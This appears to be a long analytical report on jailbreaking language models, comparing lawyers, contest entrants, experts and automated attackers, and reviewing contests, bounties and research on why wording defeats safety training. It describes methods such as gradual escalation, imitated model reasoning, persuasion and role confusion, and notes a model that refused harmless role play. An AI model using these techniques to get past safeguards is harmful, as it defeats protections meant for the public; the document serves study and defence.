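The person asking the question may mean no harm, and the conversation may look nothing like a jailbreak. Blair and colleagues cite a chatbot that New York City provided for businesses, which said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants on rental assistance. In New York, landlords can't legally turn people away because of a lawful source of income. They also cite a case in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy, even though the chatbot had also linked to the correct version.

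DLA Piper's work differs from Walls's mainly in what it tests for. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), the firm says it borrows some methods of wording prompts but concentrates on the legal and reputational content of the answers, "as opposed to the technical breaking of the system". It treats technical attacks as a separate and equally important job, and has an alliance with the data company Scale AI to cover them.

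By then DLA Piper's lawyers had tested a virtual shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and one company's internal assistant. Companies often adapt a model they have bought or downloaded and assume that its original safeguards will survive. The firm found that some changes let users get answers that the original model would probably have blocked. Data science teams often assured the lawyers that a change hadn't "touched" the safeguards, but testing then showed that it had.

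Roll Call's *Law firm use of data scientists grows alongside AI's challenges* (2024) also reported that DLA Piper routinely does this work for clients, and it has competitors. ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024) describes the approach of Luminos.Law, a firm of lawyers and data scientists that ZwillGen later bought. Luminos.Law's testers decide what to look for by asking which harms would create the greatest liability. That is a sensible way to protect a client, but a chatbot could do a lot of damage for which nobody can sue, and a team working from liability alone might leave that until last. Blair and colleagues accept part of this point, and say that legal categories should complement the usual lists of social harms instead of replacing them.

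Both firms also offer secrecy. Luminos.Law tested under legal privilege, which lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court, and DLA Piper's *AI legal red teaming for retail companies* advertises the same protection. Walls posts his findings within hours or days, and anyone can dispute them, whereas a law firm reports to its client, which can fix the fault or quietly leave it unfixed. DLA Piper's account of its first year names no clients and gives no failure rates, so outsiders can learn the general lessons but can't check them.

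### Is it the legal training?

Blair and colleagues make the fullest case that lawyers have a talent for finding jailbreaks. "Human lawyers are linguists," they write, and a lawyer who tests a chatbot is essentially "deposing the model". In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial, often rephrasing a question that the witness would rather not answer. They expect this skill to carry over because chatbots also work through language, and clever wording can get around their safeguards. The firm labels the paper as attorney advertising.

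Other legal habits also seem useful for finding jailbreaks. Lawyers read rules closely to find exactly where they stop applying. They also learn to distinguish cases, which means arguing that an earlier decision doesn't govern the present case because an important fact is different. Since a model's refusals don't follow a fixed rule, arguing that a request is different might well have some effect. A cross-examiner gets a witness to agree to one small point after another until the last is awkward to deny, which is similar to gradual escalation.

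But these similarities are easy to find once you know what Walls does for a living. The same technique would look like a natural product of his job if he sold cars or taught small children. Microsoft researchers published it before he wrote about it, and a former improv performer interviewed by Inie and colleagues gave an equally plausible account based on play. Security researchers can also imitate legal language. Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* reports that many models deferred to legal-sounding text, although Claude, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard resisted it.

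The comparison with a witness also has a weak point. A witness who gives two incompatible answers has probably lied or misremembered, which a good lawyer can use, but a chatbot may answer differently each time because its output is partly random. Blair and colleagues themselves warn that asking a question 100 times may produce 100 different responses. A contradiction therefore reveals much less than it would in court, though this hardly matters to a firm checking for legal liability, since one unlawful answer to one customer can be enough to create it.

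DLA Piper found that its lawyers brought out legal risks more effectively than its automated testing did, because they wrote more realistic questions and adapted them to the answers. This is plausible, but the firm published no figures and was selling the lawyers' time. It also compared the lawyers only with software, which a patient nurse or an experienced complaints handler might have beaten too. Because the firm pairs its lawyers with data scientists, even an impressive result wouldn't show how much the lawyers contributed.

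The individual cases also don't settle whether legal training helps. There are only a few, including the Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena, and they support different conclusions. Walls is skilled at jailbreaking but uses a method that others published, Gollo noticed prejudice that his background may explain better than his job, and Losey ran out of time.

There is a much stronger case that legal knowledge helps testers recognise a failure. The New York chatbot's answer about landlords is short, polite and confident, and a tester who didn't know the city's housing law would probably have passed it. The CSET researcher avoided that problem by inventing laws, but a company also has to test a real product on real laws, which requires someone who knows the correct answers.

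Nobody appears to have compared professions under equal conditions. A fair test would give lawyers and other people who work with words the same models and amount of time, and match them on jailbreaking experience. It would also score getting past a refusal separately from spotting an unlawful answer, because a lawyer could be much better at the second than the first. DLA Piper could run a small version by having its lawyers and data scientists work separately on the same chatbot.

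## Why can skill with language get past safety training?

Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. Some with no training in computing succeeded, although participants who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

Skill with language can get past safety training because a model's abilities and its refusals come from different stages of training. The model first learns from text that includes many languages, styles and formats, as well as some dangerous information. Safety training uses far fewer examples and doesn't remove the knowledge behind the answers it discourages. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, the computer scientist Sameer Singh compared safety training to putting a pleasant mask on something "really huge and scary".

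### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text in a likely way, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can word a harmful request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The aims then conflict, and the model sometimes answers.

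The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's refusals carry over to fewer situations than its abilities do. A model may understand a request in an unusual form because that form appeared in its original training text. If nothing in its safety training looked similar, it may answer as though the request were harmless.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them built on these two ideas. They could only chat with the models and couldn't see their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. One combination of methods raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude, and for every request at least one method worked on each model. The best methods did about as well on 317 further requests that the researchers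 hadn't seen when designing the attacks.

Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. One method worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, but on none when the researchers reversed its instructions. A popular prompt from a website where users shared jailbreaks worked on 75% of the requests, more than all but one of the other methods.

The same popular prompt failed every time on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless question in that format, so the training made it somewhat less useful to ordinary users. Other methods still worked, so the training had not made Claude much safer against someone willing to try several.

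Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to solve the problem. Competing objectives result from what developers reward in training, whatever the model's size. Greater ability can make mismatched generalisation worse. Some complicated attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't interpret them.

Both explanations are loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Wei and colleagues gave them some support by using them to design new attacks that worked, but they could not see how either company had trained its model and called their confirmation indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported evidence for mismatched generalisation, finding that combining techniques got past a model that could resist each one alone.

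### How models infer who is speaking

A newer explanation is that models infer the source of a passage largely from its style. A chatbot receives everything as a single stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it reads and its own earlier reasoning. Hidden labels mark where each part came from, and developers train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models still rely largely on style when the label contradicts it, and calls this role confusion. Two of the paper's three authors are independent researchers.

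The programmer Willison (2026) summed up the finding that June by writing that models seem to take the style of a text "more seriously than the actual text". Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any text that imitates a more trusted source. When a user writes such text to get a forbidden answer, it is also a jailbreak.

To measure role confusion, the researchers took ordinary passages from the web and put each one under several labels. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which label a passage had. Since the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. But when the researchers removed the labels from a conversation about gardening, the probe still identified the model's reasoning, with an average score of 83%, compared with 85% with the labels in place. When they labelled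 the whole conversation as the user's words, the score was again 85%.

The researchers also tested whether text that imitates a model's own reasoning could defeat safety training. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three.

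The quality of the argument in the added text hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model reworded the text to remove its style while keeping its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results count against the theory that lawyers should make good jailbreakers because they argue well. They fit better with the idea that jailbreaking takes an ear for how different kinds of text sound, which a novelist or a mimic might have as well as a lawyer.

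A language model wrote the imitations in this experiment, so the results don't show that human jailbreakers succeed in the same way. Ye and colleagues also used their probes on only four open models, all much smaller than the leading ones. And many jailbreaks don't involve imitating a trusted source.

Longer conversations can also move a model away from its usual character, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They used these records to calculate how far a model had moved from the assistant character. They concluded that training steers a model towards that character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

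Coding and practical questions kept the models in their usual character. Emotional conversations, and ones that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, tended to move it away from that character, which sometimes led to harmful replies. When the researchers limited this movement, the models also resisted jailbreaks that gave them another persona better than before. This may explain Walls's observation that earlier parts of a conversation shape what a model does later. It might also explain why Pliny talks of "bonding" with a model, though nobody has tested that.

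### Why a chat window is enough

If style and context affect refusals, a jailbreaker can change both by typing. Someone who notices whether a refusal is curt, apologetic, or offers help with part of the request can also tell which change of wording made progress.

People who build automated attackers have had to give them the same kind of information. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe a search program that uses one language model to rewrite attacks on another. They note that the program searches more or less at random if it learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so they gave it the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 from another model.

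Access to a model's weights does allow attacks that no person would think of. In 2023 Matt Fredrikson, who now runs Gray Swan, and his colleagues developed a way to calculate strings of near-gibberish that made open models comply. The same strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude until the companies updated them. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Science News that such automated attacks were "much more powerful than a human trying to guess" what a model would do. Within a year, an experiment seemed to show that people were more effective than automated attacks.

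### People against software in 2024

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people try to get four defended models to produce 240 kinds of harmful behaviour, taken from a standard test set. A tester had up to 30 minutes for each behaviour, using a chat window, and if the first tester failed, one or two others could start afresh. Reviewers and a language model checked the results.

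Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks, two of which had full access to the model's weights. In the combined figure, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, in its developers' own tests |

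According to the paper's summary, humans succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that report single-digit rates under automated attack. Humans did exceed 70% against three of the four defences. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, the least successful of which broke it 16% of the time. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated results for CYGNET, a closed system from Gray Swan, because they took the automated result from an earlier paper.

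They also published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. These are useful for studying how people jailbreak models, but the collection leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

The main problem with the comparison is that the people could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues didn't test people limited to one message or software given several turns. They left out the Microsoft researchers' gradual-escalation attack, probably the closest automated equivalent, because its code wasn't yet available. So the people may have won because they were people, because they had more turns, or both. Li and colleagues say much the same, and don't claim that human red teaming is superior.

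Later work suggests that multiple turns account for a good part of the gap. In *AutoAdv* (2025), one automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% with five turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that longer conversations exposed more failures on the same harmful requests. But extra turns give an attacker extra tries, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a method's higher score may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change tactics, or a larger search.

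Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, converted each of the human conversations that Li and colleagues had published into a single message. These messages succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and sometimes did better than the original conversations. The figures are generous because the researchers began with jailbreaks that had already worked and counted the best of three conversions. They also used different target models. Still, the result suggests that people may need the conversation more for discovering what works than for delivering the attack.

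Scale AI, which ran the study, used experienced red teamers rather than amateurs, and most of them had tested at least three leading models before release. All had university degrees, but few had studied biology, which made it harder for them to attack a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They found the 30-minute limit too short for these questions, so Li and colleagues lifted it and stopped the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than they had with the general set of requests. Their skill with language helped, but Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker would also need to know the subject.

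### A closer contest in 2025

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave automated attacks a fairer test by adapting them to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. The adapted attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Of the four filters that screen a model's input, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

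They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. They could compare their search program with the contestants in 29 scenarios. These scenarios involved prompt injection against AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but contestants had to find words that would change a model's behaviour.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The 100% rate for humans is for the whole crowd, usually several hundred people per scenario, whereas the program had one run of up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the program considerably.

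Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest shows that a large and varied crowd can find weaknesses a single automated search misses, but it gives little reason to think a typical contestant would beat the program.

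Automation did better in another large comparison. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 1,674 participants who made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose whether to automate, the more skilled ones may have done so more often, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation.

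### AI models as attackers

By 2026 people no longer had a general advantage over automated attackers. The newest direct comparison is *GPT-Red* (2026), for which OpenAI trained a model of the same name to attack its other models. The researchers took test scenarios that included attacks by human red teamers, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. On average, GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the people had. The researchers add in a footnote that it isn't better at everything, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider. The test couldn't settle that, because the researchers supplied the scenarios. It also compared averages, so an exceptional human jailbreaker might still do better.

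Attackers don't need special training to be effective. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four publicly available models written instructions to jailbreak nine others, then let them work without further supervision. The reported success rate of 97.14% pools all 36 pairings of attacker and target. It means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one attacker got a fully harmful answer from at least one target.

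In the preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues (2025), success rates varied widely by both target and attacker. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to 2.86% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 on 12.86%. Qwen3 did worse partly because it tended to reveal its tactics to the target and sometimes began defending it. The study had no human attackers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

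It does show that models can persuade too. The attacking models used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85% of cases, and they often presented a request as educational or hypothetical. Persuasion also mattered in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated test in which the models' results differed more under persuasion than under adaptive search.

But the attackers in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues mostly used strategies that their instructions had suggested. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in their search program's output either. People may therefore still be better at inventing kinds of attack, even if software is better at varying them. GPT-Red may be an exception, since its developers describe its attacks as novel.

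People can also make automated testing much more productive. The research organisation FAR.AI collected 67 components of jailbreaks from published papers and code, social media, forums and chat servers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 random combinations of these components with 500 guided by experts. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biology or computer attacks.

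On xAI's Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert-guided combinations met that standard, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 and 18. The experts were much more efficient, but they mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that random search had also exposed. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the experts couldn't use the skill that jailbreakers most often describe.

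## How well do outsiders do in contests, and are stronger defences shutting them out?

Jailbreaking contests are the best available measure of what outsiders can do, because organisers can log every attempt, including the failures that nobody posts online. But what counts as a success varies widely between contests, from getting a chatbot to print one odd sentence to getting a model to complete an entire computer attack.

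### The first large count

The first big contest was HackAPrompt in 2023. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts for it, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and left a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals so that software could score them and nobody would produce anything dangerous.

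Contestants could attack GPT-3, an early ChatGPT model or an open model called FLAN-T5. Schulhoff and colleagues break down about 560,000 of the prompts by model, and about 43,000 of those worked, a little under 8%. The success rate was 7% or 8% for every model, but the three may not have been equally strong. Contestants chose their own targets, and the organisers gave double points for ChatGPT because they had found it harder to fool.

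More than nine in ten prompts failed, but contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. The scoring favoured short prompts, so some later attempts came from people shortening an attack that already worked.

The prizes came to $37,500. Four of the winners, including Tagliabue, co-authored the paper, and all four listed university affiliations. The results are mostly of historical interest now, since the models of 2023 had few of today's safeguards and the contest's tasks didn't involve anything those safeguards protect.

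Gray Swan ran its first contest, which paid $40,000, in autumn 2024. It counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts against 25 models. One contestant, who described the experience in *Gray Swan AI*, finished 31st with 1,900 points, only about 400 behind the leaders. This contestant eventually had prompts that worked reliably on almost every model except three hardened ones from Gray Swan itself.

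### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 agents

The contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March and April 2025 was much larger. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents without knowing which company's model was behind each one. The agents played roles such as shopping assistant or financial adviser, and contestants tried to get 44 kinds of misbehaviour out of them. These ranged from serious ones, such as fraud or leaking passwords, to arguing that cereal is a soup, which broke an agent's instructions to stay on topic.

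*Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft's account for Gray Swan, reports 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. Contestants broke every model. Between 1.47% and 6.49% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up better than most. AISI later found almost no relationship between the models' resistance and their scores on a hard science test, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

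The average entrant made about 900 attempts and had about 31 successes. Kameron Bettridge, the security engineer from Blizzard, had 924 distinct successes. He tied for first place on that count and came fourth once the organisers took speed into account. If every kind of misbehaviour was available on every agent, there were 968 combinations, and he broke about 95% of them. The leaders had nearly run out of things to break, so their scores probably understate their lead over the rest.

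Wyatt Walls also took part. He warned people who later studied his prompts that the contest had been a race, and that he had stopped once a prompt was good enough to fool the model.

### What a 3.4% success rate means

About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), but attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had the same 3.4% chance of success and none affected the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). At 1.47%, the lowest rate for any model, the figure would be about 77%.

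Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because entrants differ in skill. Suppose a tenth of them succeeded 34% of the time and the rest always failed. The average would still be 3.4%, but a randomly chosen entrant would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real differences were surely less extreme, but any such variation lowers the figure below 97%. Variation between targets does too, because 100 attempts at a very hard one may all fail.

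One person's attempts also tend to resemble each other. Bettridge told Croft that he had an approach to one challenge that worked on every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that he spent several hours rewording it. He then tried a different idea and succeeded within ten minutes. His failed rewordings were more like one failed attempt than dozens of separate ones, but what he learned from them made the next idea more likely to work.

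Croft reports that an attack designed for one model often worked on others. The US standards agency NIST found the same in a red-teaming competition, where attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. One good idea can therefore produce hundreds of successes, so the 62,000 successes represent fewer than 62,000 separate discoveries.

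The 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to any one person's chances. It is also a poor guide to how safe a model is against a crowd, because only one member needs to have the right idea and share it.

### How small is the elite?

In September 2025 the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Most challenges involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected data, and two involved making it misjudge something, such as how urgent a support ticket was. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. Nearly all of those 217 solved the easiest challenge, but only 74 solved the last, which required several steps to reach private performance reviews.

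A third of the active players, 72 people, solved all 11 challenges, and the median active player solved 10. The top group was therefore larger than the "small elite" Bozdemir and colleagues describe, though they are right that there was a long tail of weaker players. The 93 players who solved fewer than ten averaged about five each, and only one of them beat the final challenge, compared with 73 of the 124 who solved at least ten.

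The share of players who solved everything also depends on who counts as a player. Bozdemir and colleagues defined "active" as having solved at least one challenge, so the 217 active players exclude anyone who tried but solved nothing. This definition almost guarantees a high completion rate for the easiest challenge. If the other 287 people had all tried, those who solved everything would be 14% of players, but some of the 287 probably never started.

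Of the active players who made any progress, half solved their first challenge within about 20 minutes of opening one. We can't tell how many were amateurs, because the study doesn't report occupations or previous experience. Both companies mainly attract people interested in security, so the players were probably more technical than the general public.

Gray Swan makes the strongest claim for amateurs. When it announced practice challenges for beginners, it said that some of its best red teamers started with no formal background, and mentioned writers, lawyers and students. The lawyer from Melbourne who led the original Arena fits that description. But the announcement was meant to recruit beginners and included no numbers. Croft adds that Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners, including Bettridge, who was already a professional in a related field.

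### Anthropic's classifiers, from prototype to public challenge

These contests mostly involved models with ordinary safety training. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers are better evidence on whether stronger defences shut people out, because the company has repeated the tests as the defences changed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype. Anthropic trained classifiers on a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 183 active participants.

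Sharma and colleagues estimate that the effort took more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when the answers needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers needed a similar level of detail to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the system send a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, because it had worked. A real attacker could still have exploited the error, and the researchers concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software too.

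The prototype also refused too many innocent requests to be used in a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers that blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The improved classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude for about a week. By the company's count, 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

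The invited testers had spent a similar number of hours and found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic changed the classifiers, the subject and the questions between the two events, so a less strict classifier could explain the open event's different result just as well as a more varied crowd could.

### The bounty for Fable 5

By June 2026, finding jailbreaks had become much harder. Entrants to the public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had legitimate as well as harmful uses. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private track succeeded.

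Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%, about 1,700 times lower than in the spring 2025 contest. This ratio is a poor measure of how much stronger the defences are, because persuading an agent to discuss soup is far easier than getting one to write working ransomware. The attempts also averaged only about 36 seconds each, so they can't all have been carefully planned.

The setting suited programmers, since participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. They could write the model's system prompt, connect other tools and use other AI models, but they couldn't reach the target through its API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. Because the public track's target was actually Opus 4.8, the crowd's failure and its two successes don't apply exactly to Fable 5. After launch, outsiders claimed other jailbreaks of Fable 5, including eleven that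 the bounty platform 0DIN said it already had.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic's caution that its own automated attacker achieved its 5% success rate on mostly simple tasks, some of which only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its live system on more complex and realistic tasks. Another outside partner, which Anthropic didn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions about computer attacks, and Fable 5 complied with none.

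Fable 5 was easier to break outside the subjects that Anthropic guards most closely. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) used another model to attack it and confirmed 702 harmful answers across every category of harm in the study, compared with 1,620 from Opus 4.8. No human expert took part, and successful attacks usually took one or two rewrites. Fable 5 was most vulnerable on ethical and social subjects and on child safety, whereas its new classifiers cover subjects such as computer attacks and biology.

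Old jailbreak techniques had almost stopped working when AI4I tested them. It made roughly 50,000 attempts with fixed templates, including disguised text and standard role play, and at most 0.2% succeeded. An amateur who copies a famous prompt from a forum will probably fail against Fable 5, but one who can respond to a refusal, or run a program that does, still has a chance on many subjects.

### How long experts need

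AISI measures defences by the time its own staff need to find a universal jailbreak. As of December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested, but in some cases finding one had become much slower. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An attack that was already public worked on the first, while the second required a new one.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives times for one model on different subjects. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a news report, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

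| System | Subject | Expert time for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First of two systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 hours |

The same model can take five hours to jailbreak on one subject and 10 minutes on another, which explains a lot of the confusion about how well models are protected. Davies says a developer can truthfully report strong protection in a system card, and within days people on Twitter can truthfully show the same model saying something toxic. The developer tested the narrow subjects it had spent money on protecting, while the people on Twitter tried something else. Protection also varies between companies, and Davies's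 team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours for others.

He attributes the progress to deliberate investment, not to models becoming more intelligent. He also says that attackers improve whenever defenders do, so the time taken could stay the same even if both sides make progress. Seven hours is 40 times longer than ten minutes, but it is still only one working day.

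An outsider would need longer than these experts, partly because outsiders have less access to the system. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it early versions of the safeguards, internal policy documents and models with some guardrails removed. AISI's staff could read the reasoning of the models monitoring the conversations, and OpenAI would switch off parts of the defence so that the staff could attack the rest separately. A hobbyist sees a refusal and has to guess which layer produced it. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it gives no measured time for novices.

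The newest models don't show a steady rise in resistance to jailbreaks. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer attacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more like them.

AISI made less progress against Fable 5 and could not reliably complete a long task on it before launch. AISI was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might succeed. It did get answers to single questions within a few hours, which is more than one might expect from the public bounty's figures. But the bounty required a completed task, so a dangerous answer to one question would not have won it.

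Knowing a strong published method was not enough either. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contracted testers, spent about five days trying to apply it to Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. Its testers got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

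### Results since the summer

In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The firm reported eleven possible breaks, but only four led to a working attack, and each of those needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical parts. Fable 5.1 had mostly helped with parts of the task that Anthropic allows. Another contractor, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon.

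Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, asked Fable 5.1 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on only two, both borderline. Shade learns partly from past contestants in the Arena, so new models are tested against their methods before release. This leaves fewer easy jailbreaks for later contestants to find.

Similarly, OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for computer attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% counts only refusals by the model itself, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

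Contestants have had more success with prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a contest, published in March 2026, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. Outsiders can clearly still succeed at this kind of attack, although it differs from getting a guarded model to explain a weapon.

### Priced out, or kept out?

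This record may mean that stronger defences are shutting amateurs out. An expert could once break a leading system in ten minutes with a known prompt, but the best-guarded subjects now take a skilled team hours or days. Someone with a job and a free evening can't easily match that. The bounty for Fable 5 also required entrants to work with agents and software tools, whereas HackAPrompt entrants had to fill a gap in a paragraph.

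Another possible explanation is that prize money and access rules determine who enters, and that we mistake the entrants for the only people who could succeed. The rules have become more restrictive. For a 2026 bounty on biological risks in GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and took applications from people with experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The man who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm might have been rejected at the application stage. Anthropic's verification check similarly restricted entry to its private track.

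The way prizes are structured also matters. The spring 2025 contest paid less than $3 per success, but there were thousands of successes, so a beginner could expect some progress. A bounty for a universal jailbreak pays well, but participants may never find one. The prototype's testers spent thousands of hours trying, and nobody earned the full $15,000. Anthropic eventually switched its private bounty for Fable 5 to hourly pay, partly because the work was so difficult and partly to keep participants engaged.

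That decision suggests the two explanations reinforce each other. As a target gets harder, the expected reward per hour falls, and people gradually leave unless someone pays them for their time. A company that pays by the hour will want to choose whom it pays, and will probably choose people with a track record. People who do it for fun care less about the money, but they don't enjoy being blocked the same way many times in a row.

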